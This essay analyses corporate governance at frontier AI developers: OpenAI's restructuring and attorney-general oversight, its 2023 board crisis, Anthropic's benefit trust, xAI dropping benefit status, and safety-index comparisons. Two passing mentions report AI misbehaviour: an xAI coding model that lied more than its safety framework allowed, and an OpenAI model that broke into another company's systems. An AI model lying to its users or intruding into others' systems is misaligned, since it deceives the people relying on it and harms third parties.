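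The agreements contain some protections against this. Most of OpenAI Group's directors must be independent, meaning they are not employees and have no relationship that could compromise their judgment, though the company's own board decides who qualifies. Directors who serve on both boards must take yearly training from the company's compliance officer and outside lawyers on their separate duties. The training can remind them which role they are in, but they would still be reviewing their own decisions.

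Critics disagreed about how much the concessions achieved. One of them, Weissman, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence it had ever imposed its values on the business. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), from a coalition that had urged the attorneys general to block the original plan, counted 20 concessions. It called the result a substantial improvement, though still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who helped organize the coalition, singled out the mission-only rule and the committee's power to halt releases in Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*. Both critics could be right, since Weissman was judging the nonprofit's record and Hedley was judging its new powers.

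### The attorneys general as enforcers

Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI has outside enforcers who do not own its stock. Under the California agreement, the Foundation must give the attorney general at least 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission for the company or the loss of its right to appoint directors. The attorney general can hire experts to review the proposal at the Foundation's expense. Senior people from the company must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of a Foundation committee must be available twice a year. OpenAI Group must publish an annual report on its mission, whereas the Delaware statute requires only a private statement to shareholders every two years.

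The 21-day notice period does not give the attorney general a veto. An attorney general who objected would have to persuade OpenAI or go to court, and the agreement sends disputes to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The notice rule also covers changes to the structure, not the release of a particular model, so if the Safety and Security Committee approved a dangerous release, the attorney general might learn of it at the same time as the public.

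Unlike shareholders, attorneys general do not lose money when a model is late, and a successful case against a famous company could help their careers. But the California agreement opens with a list of OpenAI's contributions to the state, including thousands of jobs and more than $1 billion of economic impact a year, and its first condition concerns keeping the headquarters there. An official who wants those benefits to continue has a reason to be lenient with the company. A new attorney general may also have other priorities, although the agreement stays in force unless both parties consent in writing to end it.

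### *Musk v. OpenAI*

Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's alleged promise to remain a nonprofit tested whether a donor could hold the company to its original purpose. In May 2026, an advisory jury found that he had filed his claims too late. The verdict did not bind the judge, but the judge agreed with it.

The decision therefore neither approved the restructuring nor settled what OpenAI owes its donors. It did show one weakness of relying on donors as enforcers, since a donor who waits to see how a company develops may lose the right to sue. Musk also had mixed motives, because he controls xAI, a competitor that would have benefited from a ruling that disrupted OpenAI's business. A rival may be willing to pay for a lawsuit that no shareholder would bring, but it may also seek a remedy that benefits itself more than the public.

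### Pressure from a future OpenAI listing

Going public could lead OpenAI to seek changes to its 2025 agreements with the attorneys general. In June 2026, Fortune quoted a commentator who said he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked for modifications because its structure made it hard to go public at a reasonable valuation. OpenAI cannot end the California agreement without the state's written consent. But it could ask for changes one at a time, and officials might find it difficult to refuse if OpenAI said its funding depended on those changes.

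Anthropic's listing weakens that argument. It raised nearly $120 billion even though outside shareholders could not elect any directors without the founders' support and a trust with no financial stake chose most of the board. Investors may have accepted these terms because they trusted the founders to pursue growth, or because they expected the trust to interfere rarely. OpenAI would have more trouble assuring investors that interference would be rare if its Safety and Security Committee had recently blocked a profitable release.

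## Whether these structures have changed what AI companies do

The hardest test so far of a mission-controlled board at a frontier developer came in November 2023, when the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit used their strongest power over the business and fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. They had firmer control than Anthropic's trustees have today, because they made decisions for the business themselves, while Anthropic's trustees choose directors to make them. Within five days Altman was back and most of the OpenAI directors were leaving.

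### Five days at OpenAI

*AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) gives a day-by-day account based on press reports. At the time, a for-profit subsidiary ran OpenAI's business, and Microsoft owned 49% of the subsidiary. The nonprofit's directors controlled the subsidiary and apparently had a duty only to the mission. OpenAI had warned investors that it would be wise to view their money "in the spirit of a donation".

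Three of the six directors worked at OpenAI: Altman, Greg Brockman (the chair) and Ilya Sutskever (the chief scientist). The other three were Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo.

At noon on November 17, all the directors except Brockman told Altman on a video call that they were removing him from his job and the board. They named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive, and said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. Brockman resigned in protest. Microsoft, which had only a few minutes' notice, publicly reaffirmed its partnership with OpenAI but privately pushed for Altman's return. Other investors, led by Thrive Capital, and OpenAI's senior managers also pushed for his return.

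On November 19 the directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, who used to run the streaming site Twitch, and told employees that removing Altman was the only way to defend the mission. Microsoft responded by announcing that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI team there. The next day, 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned and Altman came back. Murati signed it, and so did Sutskever, who had helped remove Altman. On November 22 the directors gave in. All except D'Angelo agreed to leave, and Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings.

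During the dispute, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the directors that their duty could not be to let the company die. One of them replied that the company's destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission". That was a defensible statement of a nonprofit director's legal duty. But the directors could not make 700 people work for Altman's replacement, and without them the board would have controlled very little.

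Accounts differ on whether the directors acted for the sake of safety. Fried and Reiter think they did, at least in part. They cite reports that directors worried about how fast Altman was turning research into products, that they learned of ChatGPT's release only afterward, and that Altman had clashed with Toner over a paper that criticized OpenAI's approach to safety and praised Anthropic's. Stokel-Walker reported that an independent review instead blamed a breakdown in trust. The two explanations overlap, since directors who cannot rely on what a chief executive tells them cannot oversee safety. But the dispute was about who should run the company, so it is better evidence of whether a mission-controlled board can dismiss a popular chief executive than of whether it can hold back a dangerous product.

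### Staff and partners with a stake in profits

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* attributes the board's defeat to "superstakeholders", meaning employees and suppliers with a large stake in the company's future profits. Ordinary shareholders who dislike a decision can sell their shares without stopping the company's work, but OpenAI could not operate without its researchers or Microsoft's computers. Altman had once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut it off.

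The employees had a lot of money at stake. Thrive bought shares from them in a sale that closed in February 2024 and valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. After Altman's removal, outside investors began pulling out of deals to buy employees' shares and considered valuing the company's equity at zero. The employees could also leave easily, because Microsoft had promised jobs to all of them.

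On this view, OpenAI's founders guarded against the wrong people. They limited investors' power but paid staff and Microsoft partly in equity, as start-ups without much cash tend to do. This gave a profit motive to people who could stop the company from operating. PBC status would probably not have protected the board, since it affects what directors may lawfully decide but not whether employees will stay.

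The chapter acknowledges that this account is partly speculation. Employees may also have signed the letter out of loyalty to Altman, or anger at directors who had explained so little. Comparing employees who owned a lot of stock with those who owned little might help separate these motives, but about 91% of the staff signed, which leaves few who didn't.

One remedy in the chapter is to give employees more shares if the company meets safety goals and fewer if it does not. Whoever measured safety would have great influence over people's pay. Such awards also usually run for three years, while some dangers may take much longer to appear. Anthropic has the same problem, since many of its employees own stock and they decide who fills the board's seventh seat if the nominating committee rejects the trust's choice.

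### Ben & Jerry's and its independent directors

Fried and Reiter found only one other company that had profit-seeking investors but let other people override them to serve a conflicting mission. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to leave an 11-seat board responsible for the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand. Unilever filled two seats, and the other nine directors chose their own successors. Unilever also appointed the chief executive and controlled finances and operations.

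The directors and Unilever kept their disputes private for about two decades. The directors later said in a lawsuit that they had objected in 2008 to a plan to close a plant in Waterbury, Vermont, because they thought the closure would devastate the local economy, and that Unilever had agreed to keep the plant open. If their account is accurate, it is a rare example of such directors persuading a profit-seeking owner to reverse an important business decision.

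The arrangement broke down in July 2021 over sales in territory that Israel controls beyond its 1967 borders. The directors wanted these sales to end, and Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew the license of Avi Zinger, who made and sold its ice cream in Israel. The chief executive also promised to stay in Israel under a different arrangement, but the directors publicly disowned that promise. At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever's securities. Unilever's market value quickly fell by almost $10 billion, but the company had just reported disappointing results, so the dispute may explain only part of the loss.

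In June 2022 Unilever settled a lawsuit with Zinger by giving him permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territory beyond its 1967 borders, so the directors had brought about the opposite of what they wanted. They won some concessions from Unilever that December, including $5 million for human rights and humanitarian groups, but the two sides were soon back in court over which groups should receive the money.

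Unilever spun off its ice cream brands in 2025. The new parent, the Magnum Ice Cream Company, imposed a term limit that removed three of the independent directors, including the chair, and the rest resigned rather than sign its code of conduct. The former directors are challenging these changes in court. Fried disclosed that he had been an expert witness in an arbitration linked to a dispute the paper discusses, so its conclusions call for some caution.

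### Guardians who do too little or too much

Fried and Reiter call people in this position "self-appointed mission guardians". Critics usually argue that guardians will do too little. Investors, founders and employees with stock press them to put profit first, and nobody rewards them for resisting.

Fried and Reiter accept this but argue that guardians may also do too much. Investors cannot easily remove them, and no one can easily measure how well they serve a goal as broad as benefiting humanity. Guardians may therefore spend heavily on their own interpretation of the mission and still fail. Fried and Reiter use the term "double trouble" for cases where guardians hurt both the investors and the mission, and cite Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI as examples. At OpenAI, Altman kept his job and most of the directors who had opposed him lost their seats. Sutskever and Murati later left to start competing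 companies. Neither gave their new company a guardian, according to Gioino's *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (2026).

It is uncertain whether the directors made OpenAI less safe. Fried and Reiter say only that it "may well" have become less safe. If the directors had done nothing, Altman would also have stayed, and researchers worried about safety might have left anyway. The crisis may also have done some good, for example by making later managers more careful about what they told the board.

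A study of public conflicts will also tend to make guardians look worse than they are. Guardians and owners who settle a disagreement quietly leave little for outsiders to study, while those who fail to settle end up in newspapers and court filings. The Waterbury plant came to light only because the two sides later fell out.

Fried and Reiter think Anthropic's arrangement is less likely to end in this kind of breakdown, because a large enough majority of investors could terminate the trust. (The share that Anthropic created for its co-founders before the listing may since have made termination harder.) Trustees who fear removal will avoid decisions that most investors strongly oppose, and if this fear is enough to restrain them, outsiders may never see investors use their power. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that such trustees are also more likely to do too little.

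Even good guardians may achieve little if only one or two companies have them. Fried and Reiter expect companies without guardians to rush into any profitable business that the others give up for the sake of their mission. Engineers can also take an abandoned project to another company or start a company of their own.

Like the replacement excuse, this objection holds only if a rival causes as much extra harm as the restraint prevents. OpenAI announced its Pentagon deal within hours of the government's break with Anthropic, so Anthropic's refusal may have prevented little harm. Restraint would do more good at a developer with a long lead, because rivals could not yet build the model it was holding back. Fried and Reiter similarly think the public would now gain less from a slowdown at OpenAI because competitors have caught up.

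### What defenders of these structures say

Anthropic's leaders defended the company's structure to TIME in 2024. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said the crisis at OpenAI had convinced him that Anthropic's approach was right, because its checks and balances made a similar breakdown much less likely. Brian Israel, the general counsel, had told worried investors and clients that such a crisis could not happen at Anthropic. One reason was that the directors the trust elects also owe duties to stockholders.

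That answer reassured investors by pointing to the limits on the trust, but those limits are also a reason to doubt that the trust would stand up to investors. TIME concluded that the trust's directors would in practice face incentives similar to those of the rest of the board. Israel also described PBC status as "a flexibility, not a mandate". In his view, it gave Anthropic room to resist being "railroaded" into launching a model it was not sure was safe.

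Noah Feldman, a Harvard law professor who advised Anthropic on its early governance, said that as far as he knew nobody had tried anything exactly like the trust, and that "even the best designs in the world sometimes don't work", but that he had great hopes for it. If the trust is an experiment, it is sensible to give investors a way to end it. Anthropic's legal advisers said the majority needed to end it would rise over time, as the technology became more powerful and commitment mattered more.

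Defenders can also point to older companies controlled by foundations, such as the Danish drugmaker Novo Nordisk. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* cites research that found such companies relatively successful, and scholars who think foundations can help them resist short-term pressure or keep to a mission. The research also suggests that these companies do best when the foundation's directors think of themselves as owners, which may be difficult for Anthropic's trustees, who serve one-year terms.

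Fried and Reiter reply that Novo Nordisk's foundation mostly needs the company's profits to pay for medical research and other good causes. The trust that controls the chocolate maker Hershey likewise uses its profits to support a school. These missions seldom require a company to earn less, whereas a mission of preventing harm from AI sometimes will. This reply is strong for Anthropic, whose trust has no claim on profits. It is weaker for the OpenAI Foundation, which plans to pay for health and safety projects out of its stake in the company and so has some of the same incentives as Novo Nordisk's foundation.

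Toner and McCauley, who both voted to fire Altman, instead concluded from their experience that companies' efforts to regulate themselves would be unenforceable without outside oversight, especially with such large profits at stake. They made this argument in The Economist and wrote that governments had to take an active role.

### Looking for decisions that guardians changed

In July, Anthropic (2026) described the Long-Term Benefit Trust as "providing a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI". Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reported that the trustees advise Anthropic's leaders on major decisions, particularly about AI's risks, but gave no example. Private advice can matter a great deal, but unless someone describes it, outsiders cannot tell whether it changed a decision or supported what the company already planned.

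The trust was slow to use its power to elect a majority of the board. TIME reported in 2024 that the trust would gain this power that November, but its appointees did not form a majority until April 2026, about 17 months later, and a resignation ended that majority in May. The trust was also often short of trustees. Two of the original five had left without being replaced when *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* appeared in 2025, and the trust had only three trustees in January 2026.

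In August 2026 one trustee, the former California judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Trustees who might want a job at the company have a reason to stay on good terms with its managers, though one such move does not show that this affected anyone's judgment. The delays and vacancies fit the criticism that guardians do too little, but they could also mean that suitable people were hard to find or that the trustees were satisfied with the existing board.

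Anthropic's rewritten 2026 policy, which dropped the commitment to pause, took effect on February 24, seven weeks before the trust's appointees became a majority of the board. The rewrite therefore does not show what a trust-elected majority would decide in such a case. The trustees may have advised for or against it, and Anthropic's published reasons do not make clear which. If they opposed it, their delay in filling board seats had left them with less power to stop it.

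Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in the same month that it dropped its commitment to pause. Its charter was the same in both cases, so the charter alone cannot explain why the company kept one promise and dropped the other. The court rulings that followed the refusal do little to explain the difference, because they concerned the government's treatment of Anthropic and not the duties of its directors.

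The clearest effect of a mission-based structure at OpenAI came through public officials. OpenAI planned to free its business from the nonprofit's control, but abandoned that part of the plan after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had influence because OpenAI had started as a charity.

Even so, OpenAI's mission has become less demanding. In 2019 the company dropped the phrase "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The 2025 restructuring removed the cap on investors' profits, partly because the Japanese investor SoftBank had made new funding depend on it. OpenAI also removed the word "safely" from its mission statement, although Fried told Gioino that this would probably make little difference because the attorneys general still require the Foundation to focus on safety.

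OpenAI's pause over Astra in August 2026 is the strongest candidate for a safety decision that the Foundation influenced. Under OpenAI's framework, Altman or someone he designates normally decides whether a model's safeguards are good enough, but the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can demand more. Altman could have ordered the pause on his own judgment, or the committee could have insisted on it. He might also have acted early to avoid a confrontation with the committee, in which case it would have influenced him without giving an order. The pause alone is not enough to tell which of these happened.

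In September 2026, the Foundation's board gained a director with more expertise, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who was one of Anthropic's first trustees. He also attends the company's board meetings but cannot vote, so he can question the company's plans without sharing responsibility for its profits.

### How xAI gave up its benefit status

xAI is the only frontier developer in this comparison that has adopted a benefit corporation's status and then abandoned it. The Future of Life Institute gives the dates:

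- March 2023: xAI incorporated in Nevada as an ordinary company.
- April 2023: It became a benefit corporation.
- May 2024: It ended that status without publicity.
- November 2024 to May 2025: In a lawsuit against OpenAI, it continued to describe itself to the court as a Nevada benefit corporation.
- August 2025: The legal advocacy group LASST and CNBC made the change public.

For about 15 months, then, xAI was no longer a public benefit corporation, and the public had little reason to know it. The status had required xAI to report on its social benefits, but few outsiders seem to have been watching closely enough to notice when that requirement ended. The delay is more striking because xAI was accusing a competitor in the lawsuit of betraying its public mission.

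xAI's behavior did not clearly change when it dropped its public benefit corporation status in May 2024. It signed the Seoul commitments that same month and published a safety framework in August 2025, so it made more specific written safety promises as an ordinary company than it had as a benefit corporation. However, one week after publishing the framework, it released a coding model that lied more than the framework allowed.

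xAI's grade in the AI Safety Index fell from D in December 2025 to F in July 2026, but this was more than a year and a half after the change of status. In between, SpaceX acquired the company, and xAI stopped answering the index's survey. Elon Musk also controlled xAI before and after it gave up the status, and he may have mattered much more than the wording of its charter. The case shows that a founder can discard a general public-benefit purpose easily and quietly. It says little about what would happen at a company where independent trustees or a foundation stood in the way.

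### Comparing developers by legal form

The PBCs did better than the ordinary companies in the July 2026 index. The averages below use the index's scores, where an A equals 4.0.

| Group | Developers and grades | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| PBCs with a mission guardian | Anthropic (C+), OpenAI (C) | 2.47 |
| Ordinary American companies | Google DeepMind (C), Meta (D+), xAI (F) | 1.33 |
| Ordinary Chinese companies | Z.ai (D-), Alibaba Cloud (D-), DeepSeek (F) | 0.74 |

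The two PBCs have the highest scores of the five American developers. If legal form had no connection to safety, the two PBCs would still be the top two one time in ten, so chance could explain this result. Legal form was also not assigned at random.

Google DeepMind, which belongs to an ordinary corporation, was OpenAI's closest non-PBC competitor and received the same grade. Their scores were 0.27 points apart, less than Anthropic's 0.38-point lead over OpenAI, the other PBC. The index is also a slightly circular test, because the Future of Life Institute includes each company's legal structure in the evidence it collects. An expert who gave Anthropic credit for having a trust would have raised its grade even if the trust had changed nothing.

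A bigger problem with the comparison is that founders choose their company's legal form. Anthropic's founders made it a public benefit corporation in 2021 because they already believed that powerful AI needed unusual governance, so some of what looks like an effect of the legal form is probably an effect of their views.

OpenAI's case is somewhat more informative on this point. Its leaders wanted to end the nonprofit's control, but the attorneys general made them keep it, so OpenAI's actions under that control are less likely to reflect its leaders' enthusiasm for it.

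But OpenAI was not consistently more careful under its stricter legal form. It dropped its general ban on military uses and added its competitor clause when the nonprofit's directors had direct control and no apparent duty to investors. It paused work on Astra after it became a PBC, whose directors must consider investors except on safety and security. The opposite order would be more likely if a stricter form simply made a company more careful. The comparison does not show that becoming a PBC made OpenAI more careful, because by 2026 its models were much more dangerous, and one of them had just broken into another company's systems.

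All the leading American developers also faced the same competitors and the same change in national politics. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened earlier promises to pause and reversed bans on military use, though only two of them had mission guardians. Shared pressures therefore seem to have influenced the direction of change more than legal form did. Guardians may still have limited how far a company went, but nobody can observe what Anthropic would have done without its trust.

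Companies also influence one another, so the comparison can understate or overstate the trust's effect. If the trust raised Anthropic's score by 0.5, and competitors then copied enough of its practices to raise their own by 0.3, the comparison would show an effect of only 0.2, although the whole industry had improved. If competitors instead took on dangerous work that Anthropic had refused, their scores might fall, which would widen the gap even if the public was no safer.
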